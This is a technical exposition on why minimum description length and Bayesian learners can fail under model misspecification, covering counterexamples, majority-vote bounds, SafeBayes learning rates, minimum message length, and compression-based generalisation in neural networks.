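Averaging avoids the failure on some data sources but not others. Plain MDL selects the rule with the shortest total description, and in the counterexamples that rule has fit the data by luck and is soon replaced by another like it. Bayesian inference keeps every rule and weights each one by how well it accounts for the data, so the lucky rules' mistakes can cancel out. On some sources, though, these rules tend to be wrong on the same cases, and averaging their predictions can then double the error.

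### From rules to a posterior

Bayes' theorem needs hypotheses that assign probabilities to the data, which a classification rule alone does not do. The usual way to convert a rule into a probability distribution, also used in the two-part score, is to give it a constant noise rate θ. The learner also needs a prior on θ, such as a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Grünwald and Langford asked three Bayesians how they would handle a prior over yes-or-no rules, and all three proposed this conversion.

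For a rule that errs on k of m cases, averaging the probability of the labels over the uniform prior on θ gives exactly

1/((m + 1)·C(m, k))

A rule's posterior weight, its probability given the data, is therefore proportional to π(h)/C(m, k). This equals 2 to the power of minus the rule's two-part total, so the most probable rule is the one that plain MDL outputs. In the first example, with 100 cases and totals of 47.3 and 60 bits, the short rule is about 6,700 times as probable as the long one.

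A learner can predict with the most probable rule alone, draw a rule at random according to the posterior weights, or take a weighted vote of all the rules. In the full Bayesian vote, a rule's influence depends on its past errors as well as its posterior weight. If a rule has made k errors in m cases, the learner assigns its prediction a probability of (m − k + 1)/(m + 2), which is 0.89 for 10 errors in 100 cases. The learner then averages each label's probability over the posterior and predicts the label whose average is above one half.

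### A source on which the vote succeeds

Whether voting helps depends partly on how widely the posterior spreads its weight. Under the grouped prior, group a contains 2^a rules that share a weight of 1/(a(a + 1)). Suppose that a bad rule fits the whole sample by luck with probability 2^(−n). Rules that fit start to appear around group n, and each later group contains about twice as many as the one before. Those in group a have a combined weight of about 2^(−n)/(a(a + 1)), which sums to 2^(−n)/n over all groups from n onwards. One of the first rules to fit has a weight of about 2^(−n)/n², so the most probable rule holds roughly 1/n of the posterior weight, and the rest is spread over a very large number of other rules.

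Averaging avoids the failure on the source that Zhu and Srebro used to find the exact worst case for MDL. There the good rule errs on 10% of cases and each bad rule on, say, 25%, all independently of one another. At 1,000 cases n is about 415, so typically no bad rule has much more than a fraction of a percent of the weight. Plain MDL picks one bad rule and errs on a quarter of new cases. The Bayesian vote combines a huge number of independent rules that are each right three times out of four, so it is almost always right and does better than the good rule.

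### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The 2007 theorem shows that the Bayesian vote can fail too. Grünwald and Langford changed their construction so that the bad rules make some of their mistakes together. Let μ be the good rule's risk, and let a fraction 2μ of the cases be hard. On hard cases every feature is a fair coin toss, including x₀, the one the good rule uses. On easy cases x₀ is always right, and the other features are all right except on a small fraction of those cases, where they are all wrong.

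With μ = 0.2, 40% of cases are hard. The good rule gets half of them wrong and makes no other errors, so listing its errors takes H(0.2) = 0.722 bits per case. Specifying a bad rule that happens to get every hard case right takes 0.4 bits per case. That leaves 0.322 bits per case for listing the shared errors on easy cases, enough for an error rate of up to 5.86% of all cases, because H(0.0586) = 0.322. If the shared errors stay below this rate, some bad rule eventually has a far larger posterior weight than the good one.

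The Bayesian vote errs on half of the hard cases, because no rule on the list has any information about them. It also errs on all the shared errors, because only the good rule predicts differently there and its weight is exponentially small. The vote's risk can thus come arbitrarily close to 0.2 + 0.0586, or about 0.259. The theorem holds for one fixed source at every large sample size, with a failure probability of about 6·exp(−(1 − 2μ)√m). It requires a heavy-tailed prior over rules and a noise prior that excludes rates of one half or more.

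In the 2004 conference version, Grünwald and Langford claimed the same range for the vote as for plain MDL, up to H(μ)/2, or 0.361 at μ = 0.2, but left out the details of that part of the proof. In the journal version, they proved only the smaller figure and said they strongly suspected the larger one was also correct.

### Why each mistake costs a bit

The number of errors the vote can make is also limited. The proof considers a learner that predicts the labels one at a time from the cases seen so far. Before each prediction, the posterior average assigns a probability to each of the two possible labels. If the vote is wrong, the label that occurs had a probability of at most one half, so encoding it takes at least one bit. The other labels take zero or more bits. The number of wrong votes is therefore at most the total number of bits needed to encode the labels.

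That total is easy to bound, because the probabilities of successive labels multiply to the probability of all the labels together, which is

Σ over h of π(h)/((m + 1)·C(m, k_h))

where k_h is the number of errors that rule h makes. A sum is at least as large as any of its terms. Keeping only the term for the best rule h* gives

number of wrong votes ≤ |h*| + log C(m, k*) + log(m + 1)

If h* has a prior weight of 0.1 and makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the three terms are 3.3, 464.4 and 10 bits, so the vote errs at most 477 times. As the sample grows, the bound approaches H(L*) errors per case, where L* is the risk of h*. Grünwald and Langford state this for every source and every prior that gives h* positive weight. The bound applies to the risk averaged over successive sample sizes, and they found no proof that the risk stays below H(L*) at every large sample size.

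The table sets the two results for the vote beside the exact worst case for plain MDL.

| Risk of the best rule | Vote: error proved possible in 2007 | Vote: upper bound on the average error | Plain MDL: exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.469 | 0.278 |
| 0.2 | 0.259 | 0.722 | 0.394 |
| 0.4 | 0.425 | 0.971 | 0.490 |

### A vote worse than its voters

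A small change to the original counterexample seems to close the wide gap between the two columns for the vote. The good rule still has a risk of 10% and 40% of cases are still hard, but each bad rule is now wrong on a hard case with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5, still independently of the others. Each bad rule then has a risk of 0.4 × 0.52, or 20.8%.

A bad rule now gets a hard case right with probability 0.48, or log(1/0.48) = 1.06 bits, so a bad rule that fits the sample needs about 0.424 bits per case, against 0.469 for the good rule. At 10,000 cases the bad rules are typically ahead by about 440 bits, and the good rule's posterior weight is negligible.

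On a new hard case, each bad rule has a 52% chance of being wrong. Under the grouped prior, the weight spreads over so many independent rules that the share on the wrong label is almost always very close to 52%, so the vote is wrong on almost every hard case. The vote's risk is therefore about 40%, nearly twice that of the rules it averages. The 2004 paper used an error rate slightly above one half for the vote on hard cases and so gave it the same risk as a single bad rule, which is too low under this prior.

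As each voter's error rate on hard cases approaches one half from above, the share of hard cases can rise almost to H(L*) before the good rule wins. If this argument is right, the vote's limiting error can come arbitrarily close to H(L*), and the upper bound cannot be improved. With a best rule at 20% error, the vote could be wrong on almost 72% of cases even though every voter is right on about 64%. This arrangement produces the most errors from the bits that the upper bound allows, since each wrong vote uses barely more than one bit and the easy cases use almost none.

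### Drawing a rule from the posterior

The learner of Zhu and colleagues, which outputs a weighted group of rules, predicts with a rule drawn at random according to its weights Q. It chooses the weights that minimise

m·H(L_S(Q)) + λ·KL(Q‖Π)

where L_S(Q) is the average training error of a rule drawn from Q, and Π is the prior, which may be continuous. The KL divergence replaces the length of a name. If Q puts all its weight on one rule, the divergence is that rule's description length. Spreading the weight is cheaper. Suppose 1,024 rules with 20-bit names all fit equally well. Choosing one of them costs 20 bits, but dividing the weight equally among them costs only 10.

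This saving does not reduce the worst limiting error, which is the same as the two-part learner's for every fixed λ. The upper bound uses the same steps as before, with the divergence in place of |h|. For the lower bound, Zhu and colleagues reuse the source with independent errors and ask whether the learner could gain by keeping some weight q on the good rule. Entropy is concave and H(0) = 0, so encoding a fraction q of the good rule's errors takes at least q times as many bits as encoding all of them. Each unit of weight therefore adds more bits on the good rule than on the best bad rule, and in a large sample the good rule gets almost no weight.

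The minimising weights have a simple form. Each additional training error divides a rule's weight by

((1 − p)/p)^(1/λ)

where p is the average training error under Q itself. If p is 0.1, an error divides the weight by 9 at λ = 1 and by only 1.09 at λ = 25, so a rule with a few lucky successes gains much less.

### What λ means to a Bayesian

At λ = 1, these weights are an empirical Bayes posterior. Suppose all rules share one unknown noise rate η. Empirical Bayes estimates η by choosing the value that makes the observed labels most probable on average over the prior, then computes the posterior over rules as though that value were known. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the estimate equals the average training error under the resulting posterior. Each error then divides a rule's weight by (1 − η)/η, as in the formula above with λ = 1.

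Zhu and colleagues show that other values of λ correspond to the same procedure with a prior on the noise rate proportional to

((1 − η)^λ + η^λ)^(−m/λ)

This prior is uniform at λ = 1 and puts more weight on noise rates near one half as λ increases. With an average training error of 10%, the estimated noise rate is 0.012 at λ = 0.5, 0.25 at λ = 2 and about 0.48 at λ = 25. At λ = 0.5, the learner therefore treats its rules as far more reliable than their 10% training error justifies.

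The exponent contains the sample size m, so the prior gets sharper as the data accumulate. At λ = 2 and 1,000 cases, it favours a noise rate of 50% over one of 10% by a factor of about 2^357, and at 2,000 cases by the square of that factor. Such a prior cannot express an ordinary belief about the noise, because a person would have to hold a different belief for each sample size. A heavier penalty fixes the learner, but Bayesian theory does not justify using one.

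A fixed prior does not have this effect. It shifts the estimated noise rate by an amount of order 1/m, which changes a rule's weight by at most a constant factor. That is too little to matter in the counterexamples, where the bad rules' lead grows exponentially with the sample. Zhu and colleagues conclude that any fixed prior on the noise rate behaves like λ = 1. Their proof assumes a smooth prior that gives some weight to the rates in question. It does not cover a single assumed rate, such as 1/3, which leads to the limiting errors worked out earlier.

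### The full posterior

Empirical Bayes uses one estimated noise rate for all rules. The full posterior in the 2007 theorem gives each rule its own rate and averages over the possible values. Zhu and colleagues connect the two through an intermediate learner that gives each rule its best-fitting rate. A rule's weight is then proportional to

π(h)·2^(−(m/λ)·H(L_S(h)))

At λ = 1 this is the two-part score turned into a probability. For a given rule it differs from the full posterior by at most a factor of about √m, which is a few bits and does not affect the limits. All the lower bounds hold for this learner and for the full posterior, so a rule drawn from the full Bayesian posterior can also have a limiting error of 0.278 when the best rule errs on 10% of cases. Zhu and colleagues list as open questions whether matching upper bounds hold for these two learners and whether the learners are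 consistent when λ grows at a suitable rate.

A direct calculation appears to answer both questions when the noise prior allows only rates below one half, as in the 2007 theorem. Consider λ = 1 and a rule with risk q of at most one half. Its training error equals p with probability at most 2^(−m·KL(p‖q)), and its weight is then π(h)·2^(−m·H(p)). As in the analysis of fixed λ, the sum KL(p‖q) + H(p) is smallest at p = 0, where it is log(1/(1 − q)). The expected weight of all rules with risk q or more is therefore at most about (m + 1)·(1 − q)^m, however many there are. This bound also covers rules with risk above one half.

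The best rule alone has a weight of about π(h*)·2^(−m·H(L*)), which shrinks like 0.7225^m for L* = 0.1. The combined weight of all rules with a risk of 0.3 or more shrinks like 0.7^m, so at 10,000 cases it is smaller by a factor of about 2^450. Their share of the posterior therefore vanishes as m grows, and the same holds for any risk threshold above 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), which is 0.278 here. If these steps are right, a rule drawn from the posterior has the same worst limiting error as plain MDL. The calculation also works for other λ that grow more slowly than m/log m, with λ·KL(p‖q) + H(p) in place of the sum. It would then also give consistency if λ grows without bound within that limit.

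The restriction on noise rates is necessary. If rates near 1 are allowed, a rule that is wrong on 99% of cases gives a very short description of the labels. The vote can use such a rule by reversing its predictions, but a learner that draws the rule and follows it is wrong almost every time.

### A drawn rule and a vote are different predictors

The results of Zhu and colleagues all concern the risk of a rule drawn at random, while the 2007 theorem concerns the vote. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) connects the two with a standard inequality, which shows that the vote errs at most twice as often as a random draw. If the vote is wrong on a case, at least half of the weight is on rules that are wrong there, so a drawn rule is wrong with probability at least one half. Averaging over cases gives the factor of two.

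The inequality is too weak to settle the older question. At λ = 1 and L* = 0.1, it doubles the drawn rule's limit of 0.278 to give a bound of 0.556 for the vote, which is weaker than the existing bound of 0.469. At this λ it doesn't improve on the existing bound for any L*, since 1 − 2^(−H) is never less than H/2 when H is between 0 and 1. When λ grows and the drawn rule's risk converges to L*, the inequality guarantees only that the vote's risk ends up below about 2L*.

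The vote's risk cannot be calculated from the drawn rule's risk alone. Germain and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, on every input, rules holding slightly less than half of the weight are wrong. The vote never errs, while the drawn rule errs almost half the time. Similarly, on the source with independent errors, the vote is almost always right and the drawn rule errs on 25% of cases. In the altered counterexample, the drawn rule errs on 20.8% of cases and the vote on about 40%, close to the maximum of twice the drawn rule's rate.

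The vote's error depends on whether the rules err on the same cases, which their average error does not show. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, name this as a weakness of the factor-two bound and review tighter bounds that also use how often two rules are wrong together. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) says that the vote usually does better in practice than a single rule drawn at random, and that the factor of two is tight only in the worst case.

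### Enlarging the model to all mixtures

Averaging over the posterior differs from adding every mixture of the rules to the model, which is the fix that Li's theorem suggested for plain MDL. The ordinary posterior is based on the assumption that one rule, with its noise, produced all the labels, and its weights express uncertainty about which one. In the enlarged model, each label may come from a newly drawn rule, so an equal-weight mixture is itself a hypothesis that the data can support. Grünwald and Langford expect Bayesian inference, like two-part MDL, to converge to the closest distribution in such a model under suitable priors.

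Their example of three rules shows why convergence is not enough. One rule, chosen at random, is right, and the other two copy the same fair coin.

To find the closest mixture, note first that the three rules play identical roles and that KL divergence is strictly convex. If a mixture with unequal weights were closest, swapping two rules would give another one just as close, and the average of the two would be closer still. So the weights are all 1/3 and the noise rates share some value θ. Half of the time the coin is right, all three rules agree on the true label, and the mixture gives it probability 1 − θ. The other half of the time one rule is right and two are wrong, and the true label gets

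(1/3)(1 − θ) + (2/3)θ = (1 + θ)/3

The expected cost per case is therefore

½ log(1/(1 − θ)) + ½ log(3/(1 + θ)) = ½ log 3 − ½ log(1 − θ²)

which is smallest at θ = 0, where it is ½ log 3, the 0.79 bits given earlier. The mixture needs fewer bits than any single rule because it is certain, and right, whenever the rules agree.

The mixture's vote errs on half of all cases, against a third for a single rule, although the source is perfectly predictable. The rules disagree only when the coin is wrong, and the minority is then always right, so a predictor that followed the rules when they were unanimous and the minority otherwise would never err. When the rules disagree, the mixture gives the majority's label a probability of 2/3, though that label is never correct. Adding mixtures makes the model larger, but it still does not contain the true distribution.

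Mixing is not always harmful. In the original counterexample, the good rule has a risk of 10% and the bad rules guess on the hard cases. The closest mixture gives the good rule about 57% of the weight and spreads the rest thinly over the bad rules, so the vote always follows the good rule and also has a risk of 10%.

The three rules also show that a heavier penalty can make the vote worse than a single rule. Suppose they have equal prior weights and the learner sees 10,000 cases. Chance differences in their training errors typically amount to about 58 bits. At λ = 1, one rule therefore has nearly all the posterior weight, and the vote follows it and errs on a third of cases. At λ = 750, the differences count for less than a tenth of a bit, so the three rules keep almost equal weights and the vote errs on half of cases. A rule drawn at random still errs on a third, which is the best any single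 rule can do.

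## Do such failures occur outside constructed examples?

Such failures occur in simulated regression problems with ordinary models and priors, where the model is wrong only in its assumption about noise. Van Ommen, who ran those simulations with Grünwald, says further study is needed to tell whether they also occur in real data.

Grünwald and Langford say several people have called their classification problem unnatural, and they agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice. The least natural part is probably the endless supply of bad rules whose predictions on the hard cases are independent guesses. Real features that agree on the easy cases usually share some mistakes on the hard ones too, so there are fewer independent chances for one to fit a sample by luck. The false assumption that noise is constant is much more common in practice.

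Grünwald and Langford answered that related failures may still arise in practice, and that it isn't clear what "unnatural" means. They conjectured that regression would show a similar but milder failure.

### Overfitting with a wasteful code

A two-part code had already overfitted badly in an experiment ten years before the journal version of the counterexample. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, drew inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and labelled them with a rule that cuts the line into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels. They then flipped each label with a fixed probability, 0.2 in the main experiment. For each number d, a program found the rule with at most d switches that made the fewest training errors. The learner only had to choose d, and the MDL version chose the d with the lowest value of

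H(L_S) + H(d/m)

where L_S is the training error of the best rule with d switches. The second term is the number of bits per case needed to state where among the m sorted cases the switches fall.

Kearns and colleagues compared this learner with a simplified form of Vapnik's structural risk minimisation and with cross-validation, which held back a tenth of the cases to test the candidates. Below about 1,000 cases, MDL had the lowest error of the three. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 cases, its error stopped falling, and Vapnik's method did considerably better. Beyond that, MDL's error dropped quickly to match that of the others.

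In the middle range, the MDL learner chose the shortest rule that reproduced every label, including the flipped ones. At 2,000 cases, that rule had about 650 switches instead of 100, so it was wrong around each flipped case, and these errors covered roughly a fifth of the line. The problem lasted much longer with more noise. At a noise rate of 0.4, the learner still fitted every label at 15,000 cases.

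The number of switches needed to fit m noisy labels perfectly, when the true rule has s switches and the noise rate is η, is about

2η(1 − η)m + (1 − 2η)²s

because neighbouring cases in the same interval have different labels when exactly one of them was flipped. At 2,000 cases and η = 0.2, the perfect fit takes 0.92 bits per case and the true rule takes 1.01, which is more than writing out the labels directly. At 4,000 cases the totals are 0.91 and 0.89, so the true rule wins. This formula puts the change at about 3,400 cases, later than in the experiment, perhaps because the best rule with 100 switches also fits a little of the noise. At η = 0.4 it puts the change at about 35,500.

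This failure always ends with enough data, because the true rule is on the list and the noise is constant. As the sample grows, the bits per case needed to state 100 switches go to zero, and the true rule's total approaches H(η) bits per case. The perfect fit still takes H(2η(1 − η)) bits per case, which is larger for any η between 0 and one half. In Grünwald and Langford's counterexample, the lucky rule's total per case stays smaller at every large sample size, so no amount of data corrects the choice.

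### Stating a boundary only as precisely as the data justify

In *Finding Outpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences* (1999), Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues replied that Kearns and colleagues had used an inefficient code. They repeated the comparison with a revised MDL code and with minimum message length (MML), the method that Wallace and Boulton began. According to Grünwald and Langford, Viswanathan and colleagues traced the bad results to a code that ignored the precision of the parameters, and MML apparently did well on the same problem. In *Change-Point Estimation Using New Minimum Message Length Approximations* (2002), Fitzgibbon, Dowe and Allison also report that the MML method compared favourably with the original MDL criterion, the corrected one, and the standard criteria AIC and BIC. Dowe is an author of both papers.

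The waste comes from locating each switch exactly, between two particular cases, when noisy labels cannot settle its position that finely. Baxter and Oliver, in *The Kindest Cut*, found that the cost of stating a boundary depends on the noise and on how different the two sides are. Fitzgibbon and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose a sender names a region R cases wide and places the boundary at its centre. A wider region takes fewer bits to name, but the true boundary is then R/4 cases from the centre on average, and the cases in between get the wrong code. If labels are 1 with probability p on one side and q on the other, the total is shortest at

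R = 8 / (KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p))

with the divergences in nats.

For the interval problem, p and q are 0.2 and 0.8 at the lower noise rate, and R is about 5 cases. At the higher rate they are 0.4 and 0.6, and R is about 49. Rounding the boundaries saves about 0.8 bits per switch at the lower rate and 4.2 at the higher. At η = 0.4 and 15,000 cases, the original code uses 8.7 bits per switch, and the true rule's total is about 450 bits longer than the perfect fit's. Rounding the true rule's 100 switches removes about 420 bits of that difference. The perfect fit gains nothing from rounding, because moving any of its switches past a case adds an error. By this estimate, a better code removes most of the true rule's disadvantage, and it helps most at the noise rate where the original learner did worst.

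A learner can't shorten the code this way in the counterexample, because each bad rule uses one feature and the learner can't specify a feature approximately. Grünwald and Langford say they see no straightforward way to improve the code there.

Kearns and colleagues also tried a heavier weight on the switches, which reduced the overfitting but made the learner slow to add intervals that the data supported. They then proved a limit on every method that judges a rule only by its training error and d/m. For any sample size m, there are two problems, and every such method does badly on at least one of them, by an amount that does not shrink with m. In one problem the right choice is d = 0, though extra switches steadily reduce the training error. In the other, the training error stays constant until d reaches m/2, where the rule becomes perfect. A method that accepts the large d in the second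 problem also prefers it to small values of d in the first. Cross-validation succeeds on both because it measures error on cases that were not used to fit the rule. But the two problems change with the sample size, as in Zhang's example for well-specified models, so the theorem does not show that any of these methods keeps failing on a single source as the sample grows.

### Regression with a wrong noise assumption

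In van Ommen's regression experiments, the learner predicts a number Y from a set of inputs. Model p uses the first p inputs in a linear formula and adds Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. The source works as follows:

- With probability one half, the inputs are random and Y is pure Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Otherwise, all the inputs and Y are exactly 0.

The best prediction is therefore always 0, which model 0 already makes. The closest distribution in the model class has all coefficients at zero and a noise variance of σ²/2. It also gives the lowest squared error, and its variance equals its average squared error. Its only error is that it has the same noise variance for every case, whereas the true variance is σ² for half of the cases and zero for the rest.

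The priors are conventional. The weight of model p is proportional to 1/((p + 2)·log²(p + 2)). This heavy-tailed prior gives model 0 about 56% of the weight when there are 51 models. The coefficients have normal priors and the variance has an inverse gamma prior. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs, and its predictions had high squared error.

Van Ommen illustrates this with 100 cases and polynomials of degree up to 50. The standard posterior's average curve overfits, though less than an unpenalised least-squares fit. A posterior trained on only the 50 or so random cases does very well. The other cases, which lie exactly on the correct curve, cause the overfitting, even though the data contain no extreme values. Van Ommen calls these cases "in-liers". When the noise is the same everywhere, standard Bayesian inference performs very well on this problem.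 The main experiments replace the polynomials with independent Gaussian inputs, at most 50 or 100 of them, and give essentially the same results.

Unlike classification, regression has no proof of inconsistency, and these experiments use finitely many models. With a fixed number of inputs, the posterior should eventually recover because all the coefficients become well determined. In the experiments with a single large model, a form of Bayesian ridge regression, it does recover, but only at a sample size that van Ommen calls "incomparably larger" than one would expect if the model were correct. The infinite case is extrapolated from how the behaviour worsens as more inputs are allowed.

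The mechanism resembles the one in classification. Many different curves pass close to the origin and disagree elsewhere. Their weighted average has a small spread at the origin and a larger one elsewhere, which is closer to the true pattern of noise than any single constant-variance model. The average therefore encodes the data in fewer bits than the best distribution in the model class, which van Ommen calls "hypercompression". Standard Bayesian inference is fine here if the goal is short codes, but the curves it averages predict Y badly.

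### Learning the weight on the likelihood

The repair weakens the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate. A hypothesis then has a posterior weight proportional to

prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. Taking logarithms shows that η corresponds to 1/λ in the two-part score. In van Ommen's example with 100 cases, the algorithm chose an η of about 0.4, or λ = 2.5, and the fit was again very good.

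The best η depends on the source, so the learner has to estimate it. A Bayesian would choose the η that makes the data most probable, but in these experiments that η stays close to 1 and doesn't improve the predictions. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm instead tries each η on a grid. For each η, it goes through the sample in order and computes the posterior from the earlier cases before each new one. It then records how many bits a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would need, on average, to encode the new case. The algorithm chooses the η with the smallest total.

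The Bayesian choice of η uses the logarithm of the average probability, while SafeBayes uses the average of the logarithms. Suppose half of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that gave the observed label a probability of 0.9, and half on hypotheses that gave it 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which corresponds to a code length of 1 bit, but the average of the hypotheses' code lengths is 1.74 bits. The two values are equal when the hypotheses all assign the same probability, so SafeBayes behaves much like the standard method as long as the posterior is concentrated. It chooses a small η only when the posterior stays spread over hypotheses with conflicting predictions, as it does in the counterexample.

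Van Ommen tested four versions of the algorithm, two that treat the noise variance as unknown and two for models in which it is fixed. The main experiments used only the first two. Both had much lower squared error than standard Bayesian inference when the noise model was wrong, and were hardly worse, sometimes better, when it was correct. Van Ommen also varied the priors, tried the two fixed-variance versions, and moved the easy points slightly away from zero. Three of the four versions consistently beat standard Bayesian inference under misspecification, with no clear winner among them, and the fourth was uncompetitive. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems on these data. In ridge regression with a fixed variance, choosing the penalty by cross-validation works with squared error as the criterion but not with code length.

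Grünwald also proved in 2012 that with the learned η, the posterior averaged over all sample sizes so far concentrates on the distribution in the model class closest to the truth. The theorem requires the prior to put enough weight near that distribution. It also requires a fixed upper bound on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to a single observation, which Gaussian noise violates. When van Ommen wrote, Grünwald had an unpublished extension to such cases and to the ordinary posterior, with a convergence rate worse by a factor of log m.

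The theorem appears to cover the classification counterexample too, if the noise prior allows only rates between, say, 1% and 50%, which keeps the ratio at or below 99. A modest correction is enough there. If the good rule has 10% risk and the bad ones have 20%, the good rule has the lower score at η = 0.8. This is consistent with Zhu and Srebro's result that no fixed λ is enough for every source, because the η that works can be arbitrarily small on other sources. SafeBayes avoids choosing η in advance, but it must recompute the posterior for every case and every value of η. It also helps only when the closest distribution serves the goal. In linear regression the closest distribution has the lowest squared error, and in Grünwald and Langford's setting it has the lowest error rate. Their example of three rules with a shared coin shows that the closest distribution can fail to serve the goal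 once the model contains mixtures.

### Separate noise rates in decision trees

A designer can also correct the noise assumption, as Quinlan and Rivest (1989) and Wallace and Patrick (1993) did by giving each leaf of a decision tree its own noise rate. Quinlan and Rivest also added one bit per leaf. Wallace and Patrick pointed out that this bit is unnecessary and allowed a wider family of priors on the noise rates.

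A decision tree's leaves help in the version of the counterexample where the good rule is the best possible one. The good feature x₀ is always right on easy cases and wrong on a quarter of the hard ones. If x₁ to x₅ disagree, the case is certainly hard, and this test catches 15 out of 16 hard cases. A tree with 20 leaves can test those five features and then follow x₀. Encoding its errors with a separate error rate for each leaf takes about 0.34 bits per case. A single rate for all leaves takes 0.47, and the lucky bad rule takes 0.40. The tree now beats the lucky rule because that rule takes one bit on each hard case, while listing the errors of x₀ takes only 0.81.

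At 10,000 cases, the tree saves about 570 bits compared with the lucky rule. Stating 20 error counts takes at most about 270 bits, which leaves roughly 300 for specifying the tree. The defence works here because a small tree can separate the noisy inputs from the clean ones. If only a complicated combination of features could identify the hard cases, the tree would need many more leaves, each with its own error count, and the learner would need far more data.

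### Codes that do not name a hypothesis

Defenders of MDL sometimes object that the two-part code is outdated. Modern MDL requires a universal code, which uses hardly more bits per case than the best distribution in the model, whichever distribution that is. In *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*, Grünwald argues that MDL built on universal codes must be consistent by Barron's theorems, so Diaconis and Freedman's examples do not affect it.

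That argument applies when the model contains the truth. Grünwald and Langford's two-part code is also universal, and the learner still fails. Replacing the two-part code with a one-part code does not obviously help. A one-part code needs probabilities for labels, so the designer must turn each rule into a distribution. Meir and Merhav did this in 1995 with the same constant noise rate, and the resulting method is close to the Bayesian posterior. Grünwald and Langford therefore expect a version of their theorem to hold for it.

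In the counterexample, a one-part code describes the labels in at most a few more bits than the best rule would, and in large samples it uses many fewer. But the corresponding vote can still be wrong on most of the hard cases. One-part codes therefore protect users who want short codes or good probabilities on average. Users who want few wrong labels need either a correct model or a different weight on the data.

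### Minimum message length

In MML, a sender and a receiver agree on a prior and a code book before seeing any data. In the strict form of the method, the code book assigns an estimate to every possible data set, and the length of an estimate's codeword depends on how often that estimate would come up under the prior. The best code book has the shortest expected total message. Fitzgibbon and colleagues could compute an approximation to it only for sequences of up to 15 coin tosses, a length with 32,768 possible sequences. The coin's bias changed at an unknown toss or not at all, and up to 7 tosses the strict method always inferred no change. In 10,000 simulated trials at each length, it located changes most accurately when it correctly reported them, but at lengths above 4 it fit the true distribution worse than approximations that needed less computation. It seems to report a change only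 when it can locate it fairly well.

MML can be inconsistent on the Neyman–Scott problem, in which many small groups of measurements each have their own mean but share one variance. Even with unlimited data, maximum likelihood underestimates the variance, by half when the groups are pairs. MML's success on this problem was a standard argument for it, and Dowe, Gardner and Oppy wrote in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* that MML "is not known ever to be statistically inconsistent". But under a natural choice of prior, the strict estimator is now known to be inconsistent too, as are the usual approximations. The model is correct here, and the difficulty is that the number of unknown means grows with the data.

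Grünwald and Langford left open whether MML is consistent on their misspecified classification problem. A referee had suggested that it might be, but they suspected that it is not. At 10,000 cases the lucky rule is ahead by about 660 bits, while stating an error count takes only about 13 bits in total, so rounding the parameters, which fixed the interval learner, can't be enough. Any version of MML that names a single rule, using a codeword of roughly the length its prior implies, and one noise rate will therefore fail in the same way. Strict MML could only escape if its code book merged the lucky rules with others or gave them much longer codewords. But that code book is optimal for data from the model, which doesn't include a source with hard and easy cases.

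### Compression and test error in neural networks

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study compression in networks trained on real images. Their one-part code splits the training set into blocks and encodes each block's labels with the network trained on the blocks before it. The regret is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding the same labels with the final network. A receiver who decodes all the labels can rerun the training to obtain the final network, so the extra bits ought to contain a description of it.

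Their main theorem shows that, for networks that fit the training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, under a code based on how often the training procedure would produce them. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least the probability they have among all the labellings that would have led to the same weights. This assumption is plausible when many labellings lead to the same weights, but it can fail when a network underfits or when its weights almost identify the labels.

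Yang and colleagues also state two bounds on test error in terms of the regret, but both appear to rule nothing out. Each includes a term for specifying which cases are in the training set, and that term cancels the evidence from the sample. With 100 training cases and 100 test cases, there are about 2^196 possible splits, so specifying one takes about 196 bits. The bound for randomised training limits the KL divergence between the training error and the error on all 200 cases, but that limit is at least 196/100 = 1.96 bits. Even a network that is right on every training case and wrong on every test case has a divergence of only 1 bit. The bound for deterministic training also permits an error on every test case. The same calculation works for any sample sizes, however small the regret is.

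Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. A direct estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.08 with that gap. Regret's correlations with the gap were also above 0.9 for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, although three networks that badly underfitted had negative regret. Much of the correlation may come from how regret is measured. It adds up the losses on blocks of data that the network has not yet trained on, so a network that predicts new images badly tends to have both a large regret and a large gap.

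None of these networks was selected for having the shortest description, so the correlations don't show whether selecting that way would favour a worse classifier. A direct test would require fitting many candidate networks to noisy real data, choosing the one with the shortest total description, and checking whether it still classifies worse than the best candidate as the sample grows.
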